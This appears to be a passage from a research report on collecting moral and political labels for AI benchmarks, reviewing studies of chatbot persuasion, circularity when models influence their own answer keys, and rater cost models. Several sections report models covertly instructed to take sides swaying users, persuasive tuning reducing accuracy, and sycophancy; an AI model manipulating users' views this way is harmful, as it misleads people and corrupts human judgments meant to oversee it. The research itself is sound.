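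Fixed text written by a model can still mislead. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 American adults saw mock search results on raw milk, fluoride in water and other disputed health topics, and the AI-written summaries influenced their views. A briefing drafted by a model therefore needs the same review by people on different sides of the issue as any other briefing.

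### Models that persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how far language models shift political opinions when the designer gives them a side to argue, using 19 models, 707 issues and 76,977 British participants. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate, so a chat full of factual claims can leave people worse informed.

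A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the effects of chats that aren't meant to persuade fade at a similar rate, more than half of the shift in labels collected right after such a chat would disappear within a month.

More recent models can also be more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This is a reason to limit the length of replies when a chat is meant to replace talking with fellow citizens,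 since participants in a deliberative poll don't face such long, nearly instant replies.

A model can sway people without openly declaring a side. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, secretly instructed an older model, GPT-3.5, to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and had 299 American partisans consult it. In one task, participants divided a city budget between four services. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave 5.5 more to veterans. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about half of those who talked to a biased version recognised the bias, and that it swayed them just as much as the rest. On two little-known topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved members of both parties in the liberal direction.

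A larger and newer experiment is more reassuring about models that are not told to take sides. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans discuss gun control, immigration, policing and taxes for three minutes each, some with a model and some without. They chose models whose own answers on the topic were unusually conservative or liberal. Models told to argue for their side moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards it than models in natural conversation did. The natural conversations did not move people towards the model's position (−0.2 points), and the data rule out an effect as large as the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. An earlier version of the paper reported effects of up to five points in informational chats, and that outdated figure is still in circulation.

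This doesn't contradict DeliberationBench, where ordinary chatbots did change average opinions. A model can change people's minds by informing them without moving them towards its own answer. The shorter experiment also pooled eight proposals, so increases in support for some could have cancelled out decreases for others. It recorded only support or opposition, which misses small changes that a scale would detect.

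Luettgau and colleagues found even less influence. In their second experiment, with 1,711 participants, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed made no difference to people's beliefs. Their participants were researching topics, while those in the large persuasion study were discussing a single opinion, and people may be harder to persuade when they have a factual task. The result is also some evidence against sycophancy as the reason opinions spread out in DeliberationBench.

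### Moral advice

There is less direct evidence on moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were. One scenario was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral conversation.

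| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The changes look durable, but the chatbot may not have caused them. It always argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time anyway, because some of them were extreme by chance. The neutral scenarios averaged close to the middle, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been a simpler way to settle the question. Neither group's average rating crossed the midpoint, so a chat like this would change many ratings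 but not necessarily the majority verdict.

Two other studies examine whether people respond to a model's reasons or only to its verdict. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice on a moral dilemma influenced people with or without an argument. But *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that recommendations with reasons swayed moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people did, while recommendations without reasons were less effective. Some participants said in interviews that the AI had access to humanity's ethical norms and lacked emotional bias.

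Either result is a warning for survey design. Respondents who adopt a verdict without hearing a reason have not deliberated, and those who accept a reason because they think the machine is impartial have only partly deliberated. A model that helps respondents with a moral item should therefore never say which answer it favours. Researchers could also test for deference by giving one group only a verdict and another only the considerations. If the verdict changes people's answers as much as the considerations do, the longer chat may also be working through deference.

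### Models that ask questions

A model that only asks questions seems the safest kind, because the respondent has to supply the content. It could ask what matters most in the charity item, then whether the answer would change if the exaggerated story were about the respondent's own child. It would also meet Lerner and Tetlock's condition that respondents not know their audience's views.

The most closely related experiments are about checking facts and choosing parties, not moral values. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested a chatbot that led people in three countries through five steps for judging a dubious news item, such as checking whether the picture matched the text. Other groups received a static text, links or nothing. As the paper's title indicates, using the chatbot did not reliably teach people to judge such items for themselves.

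One of its published conversations shows how this can happen. The chatbot asked an American participant to compare a picture and its caption, and the participant replied that it was "a good topic". The next answer was just as vague, but the chatbot carried on and wrote the summary itself. A survey could count that person as having completed a guided reflection, although the chatbot supplied all the reasoning.

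In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that gives voting advice mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterward, though the median rating was only 5 out of 7. Frequent chatbot users were more than twice as likely to report a higher gain, perhaps only because people who like chatbots rate them generously.

A third option is for the model to raise viewpoints nobody has mentioned. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) had groups of four students discuss Dutch climate policies in a chatroom. Every few minutes, one version of the model introduced a viewpoint missing from the discussion, based on a survey of more than 12,000 people. The other version summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Fewer students moved further in their group's initial direction when the model introduced missing viewpoints.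 The study had only 16 students, so the result is only suggestive, but the idea would transfer well to a survey, where the model would pass on objections that real people have made instead of inventing its own.

Questions can also steer respondents. In the egg item, "How do you think the hens experience the cage?" favours one side, and "Who can't afford the dearer eggs?" favours the other. A team could reduce this by fixing the questions in advance, randomising their order, and requiring a substantive reply before the model moves on. The team should also stop the model from praising answers, because praise signals to respondents which answers are preferred.

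### When models help to make their own answer key

If respondents talked to a model before answering, their labels may already contain some of the model's opinion, and using them to grade models becomes partly circular. Suppose that a chat pulls the average answer some fraction *k* of the way towards the model's own answer:

assisted label = unassisted label + *k* × (model's answer − unassisted label)

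If chatting with a model moves respondents' answers part of the way towards its own, the distance between the model and the label shrinks by the same fraction, though the model hasn't changed. In an invented example, the unassisted label for the charity item is 6.2. Model A answers 3.2, and respondents who chat with it move a fifth of the way towards that, to 5.6. Model B answers 8.2 and takes no part in the survey.

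| | Model A's distance | Model B's distance |
|---|---|---|
| From the unassisted label (6.2) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| From the label after chats with A (5.6) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The chats have reversed the ranking. A developer could cause this unintentionally, just by using its own model to save money on a survey.

If respondents come to agree with a language model, that alone doesn't show that its arguments were good. People follow biased models even when they notice the bias, and sometimes follow advice that comes with no argument. Agreement may still reflect good arguments, since people can judge arguments for themselves to some extent, and a label ought to change when respondents learn something relevant.

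Natural conversations did not draw people towards the model's position, which is a better reason not to worry about circularity. If this also holds for moral questions, *k* is close to zero for a model that takes no side, and the circularity is slight. Nobody has tested that, and respondents may have weaker views about an unfamiliar dilemma than about gun control or taxes.

The most obvious precaution is to mix models, which reduces quirks peculiar to one model but not a lean they all share. Suppose six models all push an item's average down by 0.5 points, and each adds its own quirk with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging over the six reduces the standard deviation of the quirks to about 0.12 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged. Some shared lean is likely. When Aldahoul and colleagues put 46 questions from a large American voter survey to 41 models, all of them leaned Democratic overall. They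 traced much of this to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In three model families, most of the raw versions answered close to the political centre, while all the finished assistants leaned clearly towards the Democrats. Models did differ on particular issues such as policing, where mixing would help more.

Grading a model only against labels from people who hadn't talked to it would stop it from directly influencing its own score. For example, Model A's answer to the charity item would be compared only with the answers of people who had talked to other models or to none. This wouldn't remove a bias that A shares with the other models.

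A warning might make respondents more careful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants saw a warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views. But less persuasion doesn't always make for a better label, because someone who distrusts the model may also ignore a good argument.

An unassisted comparison group is more useful than any of these because it measures how much circularity affects the results. The benchmark's builder randomly assigns respondents to answer with or without the model, publishes both sets of labels and scores every model against each set. If the ranking stays the same, circularity doesn't matter much for that benchmark. If it changes, readers can see which items are responsible. Keeping the group unassisted is harder now that some respondents consult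 chatbots on their own.

Even then, researchers can't tell which of two different labels is better without answers, at least on a sample of items, from people who deliberated without any model. If those people put the charity item at 4.0, the chats with model A moved the label in the right direction, and A deserved its improved rank. If they put it at 7.0, A's rank improved because the chats made the label worse.

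Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, propose making DeliberationBench cheaper by testing each new model on simulated users and recruiting people only when the simulation produces something unusual. They intend to check the simulation against human experiments first. That check would have to be repeated as models change, because a simulated user built from one language model may find another model's arguments convincing for the same reasons that the other model produced them. An occasional error of this kind may be tolerable when screening new models, but using simulated users for labels would remove the human judgment that the benchmark is supposed to record.

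## Cost and throughput per benchmark item

These designs are all cheap for a single question, but a benchmark may need answers to thousands. A hypothetical benchmark of 5,000 moral scenarios with 25 raters each would require 125,000 answers. The total cost depends mainly on how long each answer takes and how many scenarios can share a briefing.

### The cost model

The cost of the raters is

rater cost = *N* × *K* × (*B*/*m* + *A*) / 3600 × *w* × (1 + *f*) / *u*

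A benchmark has *N* items, and *K* raters answer each one. A rater spends *B* seconds reading a briefing that covers *m* items, then *A* seconds answering each item. Raters earn *w* per hour, the survey platform charges a fee *f*, and the team can use a share *u* of the paid answers. Each briefing costs *c* to write, which adds (*N*/*m*) × *c* to the total cost.

Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and allows no less than $8, according to its page *What is your pricing?*. It adds a fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits and 42.857% for companies. The table assumes that participants earn $12 an hour and that every answer is usable.

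| Design | Seconds per answer | Hours of rater time | Pay | With academic fee | With corporate fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap answer | 20 | 694 | $8,300 | $11,100 | $11,900 |
| Five-minute briefing shared by ten items | 30 + 40 | 2,431 | $29,200 | $38,900 | $41,700 |
| Three-minute briefing for every item | 180 + 40 | 7,639 | $91,700 | $122,200 | $131,000 |

Before fees, that is $1.67, $5.83 and $18.33 per item. Fees differ between platforms. CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing* lists a fee of 25% for academic and non-profit research and 40% for other customers. All amounts below include only pay.

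Longer sessions cost more per hour. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo suggesting that a study attracts a narrower range of people if it pays less than about $12.50 an hour for sessions of up to 15 minutes, or $16 an hour for half-hour sessions. One briefing and ten answers take 11 minutes and 40 seconds, so the shared design fits the lower rate. Putting three briefings in one session would raise the hourly rate by about a third.

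The usable share is harder to predict. Prolific doesn't charge for people who abandon a study, but dropout slows recruiting and can bias the sample. The team usually pays people who finish without reading the briefing. At 200 words a minute, a five-minute briefing is 1,000 words, nearly three times the length of the longest German text, and most respondents failed the reading check on that text. If a fifth of the answers were unusable, the shared design would cost $36,500 instead of $29,200. A one-minute quiz after each briefing would add only $2,500.

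Forty seconds per answer may also be too low. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, budgets 576 hours for raters to make 14,400 judgments of model responses, or 144 seconds each. If each moral answer took that long, including its share of the briefing, the 125,000 answers would cost $60,000. The protocol sets the budget for human judgment first and cuts the number of items to fit, which is sensible for a moral benchmark too.

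### Writing the briefings

The shared design needs 500 briefings and the individual design needs 5,000. Suppose each briefing takes three hours of research, drafting and review by people on different sides, at $40 an hour. The shared design's briefings then cost $60,000, twice as much as its raters, and the individual design's cost $600,000, six and a half times as much as its raters.

A language model could draft the briefings, and people could then spend half an hour checking each one. At the same hourly rate, that would cost $10,000 or $100,000. Half an hour may be enough to check a few facts, but it leaves little time to notice a missing argument. Having two teams write competing briefings for every item would double these amounts, so that check is worth trying on about 40 items first.

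Sharing briefings is therefore the most effective way to save money, since it reduces both reading and writing. It works only if the ten items draw on the same facts. Ten scenarios about charity advertising could share a briefing on fundraising, but that briefing would not help with a scenario about a broken promise.

### Adding a week, or a weekend

A time delay adds a second session, and Prolific requires each session to meet its minimum hourly pay rate separately. In the three-wave dilemma study, 288 of 461 recruits remained after the second wave and an attention check. At that retention rate, a team needs 40 people in the first session to end up with 25.

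Suppose people spend 40 seconds per item reading the briefing and the scenarios in the first session. A week later, they spend 50 seconds per item looking at the briefing again and answering. The pay is then

5,000 × (40 × 40 + 25 × 50) / 3600 × $12 = $47,500

This is 63% more than the same briefing without a wait. If 84% of people came back, as they did between the second and third waves of that study, the cost would fall to about $41,000. Asking for snap answers twice, a week apart, would cost about $21,700.

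Deliberation is far more expensive. The 1994 Manchester poll paid each of its 301 participants £50, which came to about £15,000, or £290 for each of the 52 items, before travel, hotels and moderators. A fairer comparison assumes 25 people at each event and the same ten and a half hours of formal sessions as in Manchester. At 52 items per weekend, labelling 5,000 items would then take 97 weekends and about 25,000 hours of participants' time, ten times as many as the shared briefing. At $12 an hour, that time would cost $303,000.

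Even this estimate is probably too low, because all 52 items in Manchester were about crime. Scenarios about lying, animals and medical care would need separate briefings, experts and discussions. A conversation with a language model would cost much less. If one ten-minute chat, the average length in DeliberationBench, could cover ten items, the raters would cost $41,700.

### Raters per item

Using fewer raters is the easiest way to reduce the cost, but it makes the majority verdict less reliable. With five raters, an item that 60% of the population approves of gets the label "disapprove" 32% of the time, because three or more of the five happen to come from the minority. The table shows how often the raters' majority verdict differs from the population's.

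| Approval in the population | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 60% | 35% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 70% | 22% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Five raters are enough for items on which 80% of people agree, but on contested items even 25 raters leave a lot of error. Labels that record an average have the same problem. If answers on a 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 3, the average of 25 answers has a standard error of 0.6, which is as large as the briefing effect in the charity example.

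With $8,300, a team could buy either 25 snap answers per item or seven answers after a shared briefing, not counting the cost of writing the briefing. Suppose 60% of the population would approve of an item after the briefing. If 60% would also approve without it, 25 snap raters produce the wrong label 15% of the time and seven briefed raters 29% of the time. If only 45% would approve without it, the snap raters are wrong 69% of the time. On a benchmark that mixes these two kinds of item, the briefing is the better buy only if it reverses the majority on more than about a quarter of them. Reversals were much rarer than that in the few comparisons available. Briefings reversed no majority on the American list of policy proposals, though the proposals were not randomly selected, and prompts to think of reasons barely changed average moral verdicts.

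*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to study how many ratings it takes to compare two models. The simulations were based on five sets of human ratings, including judgments of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. One simulated model answered like the human raters and the other was slightly noisier. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the two apart on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) covers seven datasets. On six of them, the smallest sufficient budget for one measure of average error used 50 or 100 raters per item.

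Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the best balance between items and raters depends on the score. When the score is how often a model matches the majority verdict, adding items generally helps more than adding raters. Extra raters matter most when the score depends on the full spread of opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions, also favours more items when the budget is large.

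Errors in labels from five raters partly average out over many items, but the individual labels remain unreliable. Suppose that 60% of people approve of every item, so the majority of five raters is wrong about 32% of the time, and that two models match the true majority on 90% and 80% of items. If the label errors are random, the models score about 64% and 61%. With 5,000 items, that gap is still large enough to rank them correctly, but both scores are far too low and the gap has shrunk from ten points to less than four. The label for any particular scenario still has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

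When ten items share a briefing, the same 25 people answer all of them, so if that group is unusually strict, all ten labels will be too strict. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect using comments rated in batches of 20. When their simulation accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart doubled on some measures and rose fivefold on others. Each label is as accurate as before, but 5,000 items rated in batches give a less precise estimate of a model's overall score than 5,000 items rated by separate groups. A team could give different raters different combinations of items within a topic, though each rater would still have to read the briefing.

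### When annotators argue

Adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that most people make, so some researchers have instead spent the money on having annotators argue with each other. These researchers mostly used questions with right answers so that they could measure accuracy.

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) asked crowdworkers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules are tricky. For example, a country's president counts as having lived there, but someone who works in a city doesn't count as having lived in it. Workers earned five cents for each of three tasks: answering, writing a justification, and reconsidering after reading an argument from someone who disagreed.

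Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for those who answered, justified their answers and then reconsidered them. The second group's answers were already 66% correct before reconsidering, so justification alone may have produced much of the gain, although different dropout rates in the two groups could also have contributed.

Drapeau and colleagues then compared methods at equal cost, spending up to $1.20 on each of 20 difficult sentences. A majority vote was right 58% of the time, and a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable reached 64%. The full procedure reached 84%. The majority vote settled after three or four workers, and hiring more didn't help because most of them made the same mistake.

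Part of this success came from selecting workers whose written justifications were complex, and the $1.20 did not cover the training used to select them. In an early version without this filter, almost as many people gave up a correct answer because of a bad argument as adopted one because of a good argument. In early trials, showing people arguments for both sides before they first answered didn't improve accuracy, which is discouraging for briefings made up of arguments. Arguments written by the researchers changed 46% of answers, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to be correct.

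*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single counterargument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On a similar set of sentences, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who read one counterargument and reconsidered. The chat took 225 seconds on average and carried a 50-cent bonus, while reconsidering took 14 seconds and carried a five-cent bonus. The chat produced about two and a half times the improvement, for about 16 times the time and ten times the bonus. The samples were small, with 38 people in the chat condition and 12 in the other.

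If every rater in the invented benchmark gave a 20-second answer and then chatted for 225 seconds about each item, the pay would be about $102,000. That is close to the $91,700 for individual briefings, and the team would have no briefings to write. The actual pay would be lower because raters would skip the chat when nobody disagreed with them, but the team would have to get raters who disagree online at the same time.

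Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had difficulty keeping discussion groups intact in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed their disagreements in sessions an hour apart. Participants were paid roughly $6 an hour, below Prolific's current minimum, for four stages of about 15 minutes each. Of the 316 participants, 78% completed all four stages, but the researchers still had to exclude 110 of the 418 groups because too few people remained or nobody was left to disagree.

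On questions with known answers, discussion made individuals more accurate, but reconsidering alone or learning that others disagreed did not. Those two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. The result supports having people discuss a question rather than just asking them for a second answer.

Schaekermann and colleagues also had groups judge whether product reviews were sarcastic, which is more like a moral question because no agreed definition settles it. Across both tasks, groups were less likely to reach agreement when members attributed their disagreement to personal taste, unclear definitions or contradictory evidence. Many moral disagreements would fit one of these descriptions, so a benchmark team could spend four minutes per person on each item and end with the same split. The label would then be the distribution of answers, and the discussion would have helped mainly by removing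 misreadings.

### What recent benchmarks collect

Several reference sets from 2026 have far fewer raters per item than the invented benchmark. The table applies the cost model to their sizes.

| Reference set | Items | Raters per item | Cost of 25 snap answers | Cost of 25 answers with shared briefings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machidon and colleagues | 500 | 3 | $830 | $2,900 |
| *GAIN* | 1,200 | 7 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
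| *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) | 251,334 | 1 | $419,000 | $1.47 million |

The largest set consists of judgments of everyday behaviour from an older collection, Social-Chemistry-101. The researchers selected entries with a single annotator and sorted them into moral categories such as care and betrayal. One person's judgment may be good enough for studying broad patterns in how models represent morality, but it is a poor label for a contested act.

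*MM-SCALE* (2026), which tests moral judgments about scenarios attached to images, averages three ratings per item on a scale from 1 to 5. Machidon and colleagues drew their three annotators for each item from a pool of five people, so each person judged an average of about 300 items. One annotator with an unusual outlook could shift hundreds of labels in the same direction.

For sets the size of the first two, a team could afford 25 briefed raters per item. The 170 shared briefings for both sets would cost $20,400 at $120 each. For a quarter of a million items, even snap answers from 25 people per item are expensive, and most teams could not afford reflective labels for every item.

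### Reflective labels for a random subset

A team building a large benchmark can collect snap labels for every item and reflective labels for a random subset, then use the subset to correct each model's score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes the statistical method, which combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used.

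For each item, let *s* be 1 if the model matches the snap label and 0 if it doesn't, and let *r* be the same for the reflective label. Then

corrected score = average of *s* over the other items + average of (*r* − *s*) over the subset

The second term measures how far snap labels flatter or penalise the model. Its 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √[variance of (*r* − *s*) / *n* + variance of *s* / *M*]

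where *n* is the number of items in the subset and *M* the number of other items.

Suppose a model matches 80% of the snap labels on 4,500 items. On another 500, chosen at random, it matches 81% of the snap labels but only 75% of the reflective ones. Subtracting that 6-point gap from 80% gives a corrected score of 74%. If the two kinds of label differ on 10% of the 500 items, the margin of error is ±3.0 points. Using only the 500 reflective labels would give 75% with a margin of ±3.8 points, and the team would need about 820 reflective labels to reduce that margin to ±3.0.

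If snap labels are a poor guide to reflective ones, including them can make the estimate less precise than the subset alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the cheap data an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimator in a form that becomes, in this case,

corrected score = λ × average of *s* over the other items + average of (*r* − λ*s*) over the subset

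Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the snap labels. In the example, a weight of 0.7 gives 74.3% ± 2.8. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance.

The correction fixes the model's overall score but not individual labels. If 10% of labels would change after a briefing, about 450 of the remaining 4,500 are wrong by that standard, and the formula can't identify them. Lowering every item's approval rate by the average shift in the subset wouldn't fix this, since some items would have moved the other way. The team can reuse the reflective labels but has to calculate a new correction for each model, because one model may make the same mistakes as hurried people while another doesn't.

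If the team picks 500 scattered items for the subset, most won't share a briefing. Giving each item its own three-minute briefing would require 500 texts and cost $9,200 in pay. If the team instead picks 50 topics at random and briefs people on all ten items in each, it needs only 50 texts and the pay falls to $2,900. Items on the same topic probably shift together, though, so the margin of error must be calculated from the differences between topics and will usually be wider. The team could also sample contested items more heavily, as long as it gives them correspondingly less weight in the average.

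With 50 shared briefings, the snap and reflective labels together cost $11,200, compared with $29,200 for briefing raters on every item. Some of the savings should go towards more raters on the subset, because with 25 raters the two kinds of label will often differ by chance. A hundred raters for each of the 500 items would bring the total to $20,000, plus $6,000 to write the briefings at $120 each.

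The same formula works if the subset has deliberated labels instead of briefed ones. With 52 items, as in the Manchester poll, and the same 10% rate of disagreement, the margin of error would be about ±8.5 points. A sample that small couldn't separate models with similar scores, but it could reveal a very large error in the snap labels. The 52 items would have to be chosen at random from the whole benchmark, so participants couldn't spend the weekend on a single topic as they did in Manchester.
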